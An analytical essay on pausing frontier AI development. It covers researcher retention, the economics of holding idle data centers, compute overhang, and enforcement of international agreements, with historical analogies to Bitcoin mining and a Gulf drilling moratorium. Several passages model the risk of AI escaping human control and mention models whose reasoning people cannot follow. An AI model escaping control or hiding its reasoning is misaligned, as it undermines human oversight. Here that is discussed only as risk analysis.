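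People who support a pause may also be unwilling to wait through one. Jacob Coxon signed the July letter while working at Anthropic and left in September, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. People who think AI is this dangerous may welcome a pause but never return to a lab that plans to resume. A colleague who thinks the pause is a mistake might stay for two years on full pay and return to work as soon as it ends.

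*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a work stoppage in which each signer would promise to stop advancing AI for a set number of months if enough colleagues at every leading lab made the same promise. Signers could take unpaid leave, or come to work and do only safety research. The stoppage would reveal more than a letter because signers would have something to lose. The proposal begins with a survey asking lab staff which version of the promise they would accept. The paper predicts that lost income, dismissal and visa problems would deter many of them.

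Such a survey would still cover only a few months that people had chosen for themselves. Labs could find out more by asking their own staff how long they would stay at half their current pay, and what work would keep them there. The answers would probably depend more on when the pause was due to end than on what staff thought of it. A year on efficiency research is a reasonable career detour, but after three years a young engineer might have spent more time away from large training runs than on them.

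## When money, chips and people wait and return together

The end date of a pause matters as much to the owner of an idle data center as to an engineer wondering whether to stay. The owner can sell now, perhaps to someone with another use for the site, or keep paying for maintenance, security and the power connection until the machines can earn money again. Holding makes sense if the data center's expected value at restart, discounted to today, exceeds its current sale price plus holding costs.

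### The choice to hold

Suppose a data center will be worth $10 billion if the pause ends on time and nothing if it doesn't. The owner could sell it now for $3 billion. Holding costs $0.8 billion at the end of each year, and the owner discounts future money at 12 percent a year. If *p* is the probability of a restart on time, holding through a two-year pause pays when:

p × $10 billion / 1.12² > $3 billion + $0.8 billion / 1.12 + $0.8 billion / 1.12²

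The right side is $4.35 billion and the left side is *p* times $7.97 billion, so holding pays if the chance of a restart on time is above about 55 percent. For a one-year pause, the threshold is about 42 percent.

The numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time shows what would persuade owners to wait.

| Case | Break-even chance, one-year pause | Break-even chance, two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
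| The example as stated | 42% | 55% |
| Chips age, so a second year cuts the restart value to $7.8 billion | 42% | 70% |
| Permanent new rules cut the restart value to $6 billion | 69% | 91% |
| Nobody will pay more than $1 billion for the site now | 19% | 30% |
| The government pays the holding costs | 34% | 38% |

The second row assumes that chips make up three quarters of the value and lose half their worth every two years.

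The fourth row is probably closest to a worldwide pause. A buyer couldn't run the chips either, so the sale price would fall, leaving the owner poorer but more willing to wait. A sale wouldn't necessarily reduce AI capacity, since the buyer might be betting on the same restart. Capacity falls when someone strips the site for parts or converts it to another use. Owners who can't pay their lenders may have to sell even if waiting would be more profitable, so mostly hyperscalers and other owners with cash can choose to wait.

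### End dates, extensions and permanent rules

The example treats a late restart as worthless, which is too pessimistic. Suppose instead that the owner sees a 40 percent chance that a two-year pause ends on time, a 40 percent chance that the government extends it by exactly one year, and a 20 percent chance that it never ends. If the data center keeps its $10 billion value, holding it is worth about $4.5 billion today after costs, well above the sale price. If the chips age as in the table, holding is worth only about $2.7 billion and the owner sells. A possible extension is therefore much worse for chips than for buildings and power connections, which an owner might keep even after giving up on the chips.

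When the first end date passes without a restart, the owner faces a new one-year decision, in which the money already spent on holding no longer matters. The threshold is still 42 percent if the sale price is still $3 billion. But a government that has missed one date will have trouble convincing anyone that it will meet the next, and if it extends the pause a year at a time, the pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

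A pause with no end date might keep more owners waiting than a long one with a firm date. If the pause has the same chance of ending each year, an owner of aging chips should hold them if that chance is above about 27 percent. At 27 percent, the average wait is almost four years, yet the same owner would sell if they knew the pause would last even three. Holding makes sense in the open-ended case because the pause might end early, while the chips are still valuable. A lender would probably prefer a fixed end date, because a loan needs a repayment date.

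Permanent rules have the largest effect in the table. A 40 percent cut in the restart value raises the two-year threshold to 91 percent, so an owner could be fairly confident about the restart date and still sell. Publishing the restart rules when the pause begins might therefore preserve more capital than promising a slightly earlier end. Virologists had the opposite experience. Their funding pause officially ended in 2017, but reviews remained slow and they still feared further rules.

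The data center is also worth its full $10 billion only if chip suppliers, lenders and researchers are ready at the restart. Suppose the owner is certain of the restart date but gives each group an independent 80 percent chance of being ready. The chance that all three are ready is about 51 percent, which is below the two-year threshold, so the owner sells. Lenders and researchers can reason the same way about the owner, and all of them might leave even though each would have stayed if sure that the others would.

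This problem is smaller if everyone believes the pause will end on a given date, because the groups' decisions are then no longer independent. It is also smaller for a company like Google, which designs its own chips, employs its own researchers and can pay for construction from its advertising income.

### Compute overhang in its strongest form

If everyone does wait, they might restart too fast. During a ban on training, chips would keep arriving to serve inference customers, and utilities would finish power connections ordered years before. Researchers would collect ideas they couldn't test, and customers would grow impatient for better models. As soon as the ban ended, labs could use the new chips, power and ideas all at once to meet that demand.

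After a two-year pause in Gan's scenario, a lab has 16 times its old compute. If ideas from the pause also made training and research three times as efficient, the lab would restart as though it had 48 times its old compute. Its research would be almost seven times as fast, and 18 months of work would take about four months, compared with 6.5 months without the new ideas.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project call such unused compute "dry tinder" and warn of "a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves". They worry more about international agreements than about an American pause, because an international one could last for years or decades. In such a takeoff, capability would jump suddenly, which also worries Nick Bostrom, and people would have missed the chance to get used to somewhat weaker systems first.

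Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticizes Plan A, the proposed US-China agreement, for holding back software from about 2030 while compute keeps growing. Compute would rise about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

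These figures are sensitive to the assumed return on compute. Under Gan's square-root rule, ten times as much compute makes research only about 3.2 times as fast, so the same year of research would take about five weeks in 2033 and almost four days in 2040. That is still very fast, but five weeks gives a government more chance to react than two weeks.

Forethought adds that more companies and countries would own enough compute to start an intelligence explosion, so each would have reason to fear that another might start one first. How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI is without a deal. A faster explosion can't make things much worse if extinction is already 99 percent likely, but if the risk is 10 percent and software alone probably can't produce an explosion, the stored compute might create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist.

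Plan A's answer is for each side to place its data centers where the other can destroy them if it cheats. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation discourages a nuclear attack, but here it would discourage enforcement, because a country that destroyed a cheat's data centers would lose its own in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories, since otherwise the cheat could rebuild. Investors would also be unlikely to welcome this arrangement.

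### How much would pile up

The best reply is that a pause also reduces the reasons to build. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a forum post from August 2023, lists what labs need to advance: chips, algorithms, tools for large training runs, and skilled people working together. A pause would reduce demand for nearly all of them. Companies would spend less on chip research and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of the work skipped during a pause has to happen in sequence, so labs couldn't do it all in the first month after a restart.

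The post also argues that an overhang is harmful only if labs use it to progress much faster than they would have without a pause. If catching up takes a year or two, safety researchers lose little of the time they would have had with increasingly strong models. Gan's figure falls between the two sides: with a one-year pause and growing compute, research that would have taken 18 months takes about 11.

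A commenter on the post objected that three new generations of graphics chips, each four times as good as the last, would bring a 64-fold improvement during a three-year pause. Equally fast progress in algorithms and a yearly doubling of budgets would make the first training run afterward about 32,000 times as large. But Del Sozzo and colleagues' data imply that the computing a dollar buys doubles only every two years, which would make the chip improvement 2.8-fold rather than 64-fold. If algorithms improved threefold a year and budgets still doubled yearly, the first run would be about 600 times as large. Both estimates assume that budgets would keep doubling while nobody may spend them on training, which the post disputes.

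Other commenters argued more convincingly that a ban on only labs' largest training runs wouldn't affect inference sales or most research, which also create demand for AI chips. One thought such a ban would leave about 90 percent of the overhang problem. So the disagreement is largely about which kind of pause people mean.

| Measure | Chips | Power connections | Ideas | Customer demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
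| Stopping training | Keep arriving for inference | Keep arriving | Build up untested | Existing models meet part of it |
| Cutting all compute by 90 percent | Few new orders | Utilities finish some projects | Build up, with a few small tests | Builds up, unless customers learn to do without AI |
| Stopping production of AI chips | Stop arriving | May stand unused | Labs test them as usual | Builds up as chips run short |

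A production halt leaves the smallest overhang because labs keep using the chips they have. Forethought leans toward this approach, which would ban new compute and chip factories but allow slow progress in software. It argues that governments could later decide to add chips, but nobody would willingly scrap trillions of dollars of data centers that had turned out to be dangerous. *Additional research for Plan A* credits the dry-tinder critique to Tom Davidson and also suggests studying a version of the plan that limits compute, partly because it would be easier to enforce.

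But better software may be a more dangerous route to the same capability. A lab short of compute has more reason to use smaller models that reason in a form people can't follow, whereas a lab with plenty can run a large model that writes out its reasoning in ordinary language. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Forethought is unsure which route is safer and prefers software mainly because that choice is easier to reverse.

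Governments could shrink the jump by ending the pause gradually. AI Impacts asks whether a limit on training runs would end suddenly or in stages, and the answer probably matters as much as how much compute has accumulated. But governments would have to keep staged limits in place despite heavy lobbying from companies whose chips had earned little for two years.

The history of arms control suggests that limits also change what people build. A comment on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes the naval treaties between the world wars. The United States improved its ships within the weight limits, Britain used a loophole, Italy misreported its ships' weight, and Japan eventually left the treaties. An AI lab with a cap on training compute would similarly look for ways to make progress that the cap didn't cover.

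### When a fast catch-up is dangerous

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* divides the risk of AI escaping human control into two kinds. State hazard comes from running a model of a given capability and adds up month by month. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model and adds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. In the scenario, full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, half from each kind of hazard. That figure is a judgment from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and other forecasts are much lower.

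To isolate the effect of catching up, Gan first assumes that safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points. Running a fairly weak model during the pause adds 0.028 to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Afterward, the lab passes through the dangerous levels faster because it has more compute, which subtracts 0.201. If the pause begins later, the model left running is more dangerous. If it begins at month 12.8 or later, waiting adds more hazard than the faster finish removes, so the pause raises the risk.

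Gan's result depends on each step being equally dangerous at any speed, but people who fear an overhang believe faster steps are more dangerous. The formulas imply that after the 12-month pause, the lab moves at least 35 percent faster at every level than it would have without the pause. If the danger of a step rose in proportion to speed, step hazard would rise by at least 0.24. That is more than the pause's net reduction of 0.173, so even the early pause would raise the risk.

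Faster progress after a pause also leaves less time to notice problems. At full speed without a pause, the lab covers the upper half of the capability scale in about 2.9 months. This falls to about 2.1 months after a one-year pause at the start, and to about 1.3 months after a two-year pause.

Productive safety research during the pause would matter far more than any of this. If the lab spends a year's pause on safety and then repeats its old path at the old pace, the scenario's chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent. If it resumes with its usual research share and catches up, the chance falls to 20 percent. The pause in the second case also starts six weeks later, so faster progress may not explain the whole five-point difference.

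### Less time to catch a cheat

Growing compute would also help a country that broke an agreement. In Gan's companion paper, a rival that starts cheating at the beginning of a joint pause needs 12 months to catch up secretly, but only 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two. Inspectors who need ten months to discover cheating would therefore catch the rival in time at the beginning of the pause, but not a year later. A rival with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months, even at the beginning.

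Gan then asks how long both countries would voluntarily keep such an agreement. They need enough monitoring to deter cheating, but each will pay for it only while it costs less than the agreement is worth. They need more monitoring as the time available to respond shrinks. With Gan's illustrative values, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when the rival's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would remain worthwhile for 31.8 months, but at twice the cost it would not be worthwhile even at the start.

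No evidence supports the particular values, so the 18.9 months isn't a forecast. But the mechanism is a problem for a pause that relies on investors' patience, because the more confident they are of a restart, the more chips they buy during the pause, and the sooner the agreement may fail. If they expect it to fail early, they have a reason to buy even sooner. Halting chip production would break this cycle, but it would also remove the growth in compute that keeps the losses from waiting so small.

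### Bitcoin miners after China's ban

China's ban on Bitcoin mining in 2021 shows how quickly computing equipment can move. Miners run specialized computers to earn newly issued bitcoins. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China had close to half of the Bitcoin network's computing power that April. The central government called for a crackdown in May, and the main mining provinces shut down mines over the following weeks. The network's computing power had fallen by about half by early July, but it was back near its old peak by December.

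Much of the equipment moved abroad, and miners elsewhere installed new machines. The American share of world mining rose from about 17 percent in April to 35 percent in August, and Kazakhstan's rose from 8 to 18 percent. Some Chinese miners hid their operations. The Cambridge estimate of China's share fell to zero in July and August but was back above 20 percent in September, which suggests that many had kept going or restarted in secret. Few had reason to shut down and wait, because China hadn't promised to lift the ban.

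Bitcoin's design encouraged a fast recovery. The network issues new coins at a nearly fixed rate, so when half the machines stopped, each machine still running earned almost twice as much. A 90 percent cut in AI compute would similarly raise the value of every chip still allowed to run, which would also increase the reward for running one illegally.

AI hardware is harder to move than mining machines. A common mining machine in 2021 weighed about 14 kilograms, used about three kilowatts and worked in a shed with fans and an ordinary internet connection. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips weighs more than a ton, uses about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. Its owners may also need an export license to send it abroad. If only one country paused, its companies would probably redirect new orders to other countries before they moved existing racks.

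Most of this capital moved abroad, which a worldwide pause would prevent. Owners could only wait, hide their machines or sell them for parts. The six-month recovery is therefore good evidence that computing equipment survives a ban in one country, but little evidence of how long owners would keep it idle with nowhere to send it.

### Drilling rigs after the Gulf of Mexico moratorium

Oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico did have an end date for their drilling pause. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010 and killed 11 people, the US government stopped new deepwater drilling in late May and said the moratorium would last until November 30. It halted work on 33 rigs, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day to rent.

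Most of the rigs stayed in the Gulf during the moratorium. Some left within weeks, including two that Diamond Offshore sent to Egypt and the Republic of the Congo. Drilling companies kept many of their crews and used the time to repair and upgrade equipment. In September 2010, federal agencies estimated that the moratorium had temporarily eliminated 8,000 to 12,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast, down from an earlier official estimate of about 23,000.

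The government lifted the moratorium on October 12, seven weeks early, but companies had to meet new safety rules. Regulators didn't approve the first deepwater well of the kind they had stopped until February 28, 2011. That wait of about four and a half months was as long as the moratorium itself. Seahawk Drilling, which worked in shallow water that the moratorium didn't cover, went bankrupt that February and blamed slow permits. A competitor, Hercules Offshore, bought its rigs for about $105 million.

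With oil above $100 a barrel, drilling recovered strongly, and by 2013 more rigs were working in the deep Gulf than before the explosion. Oil production took longer to recover. It fell from about 1.55 million barrels a day in 2010 to 1.25 million in 2013 and didn't pass the 2010 level until 2016. The moratorium caused only part of this, because older fields were also declining and new ones take years to develop. Still, drilling fewer wells in one year reduces oil production a few years later, just as starting fewer data centers during a pause would reduce the capacity to train models soon after it.

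A worldwide moratorium would have kept the departing rigs from finding work abroad, so more of them might have been ready in the Gulf when drilling resumed, but their owners would have had no income anywhere. Crews stayed when they expected the stoppage to last six months, but it isn't clear they would have stayed for two years. AI companies planning for a restart should probably worry as much about permits as about the official end date.

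### New York's data center pause

New York State began the first statewide pause on large data centers in July 2026. The order covers facilities of at least 50 megawatts and lasts for one year, according to *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (Coen, 2026). The legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul acted without waiting for it to become law, according to *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026). Hochul was concerned about electricity bills, water and noise, so the pause has little to do with the dangers of advanced AI.

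New York's statewide data center moratorium stops new construction but lets existing data centers run. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted projects at $10 billion. That is less than 1.5 percent of the roughly $700 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend on capital projects in 2026. Chips meant for a site in New York can go to one in Ohio, so the world's supply of compute would hardly change.

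Less than five months into the pause, it is too early to say how much of the $10 billion is on hold and how much has left for good. Business groups warned that the pause could hurt the state (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*). But developers have good reasons to wait. A planned data center has no idle chips losing value, so delaying it may cost little more than the land and the fees for a place in the queue for grid power. Moving can mean joining another queue, where the wait in many places is longer than a year.

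Developers may care more about what happens after the year ends. The pause is meant to give officials time to write rules, and CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* describes guidelines to protect residents and the environment. A developer who expects expensive permanent rules could leave now, even if they believe the pause will end on time. One who expects clear rules and less local opposition might find the site worth more afterward.

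If many other states also adopted pauses, developers would have fewer places to go and more reason to keep their sites in New York. Zafar (2026), in *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide*, reports that 14 states have floated similar bans, that Maine's failed by a single vote, and that projects worth $130 billion stalled across the country in one quarter.

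A worldwide ban on data center construction would leave developers with no other place to build, but there would also be nowhere to install new chips. Chipmakers would soon cut production, which they have no reason to do under New York's pause. When the ban ended, developers might still have their land and grid connections but have to wait for chips to put in the buildings.
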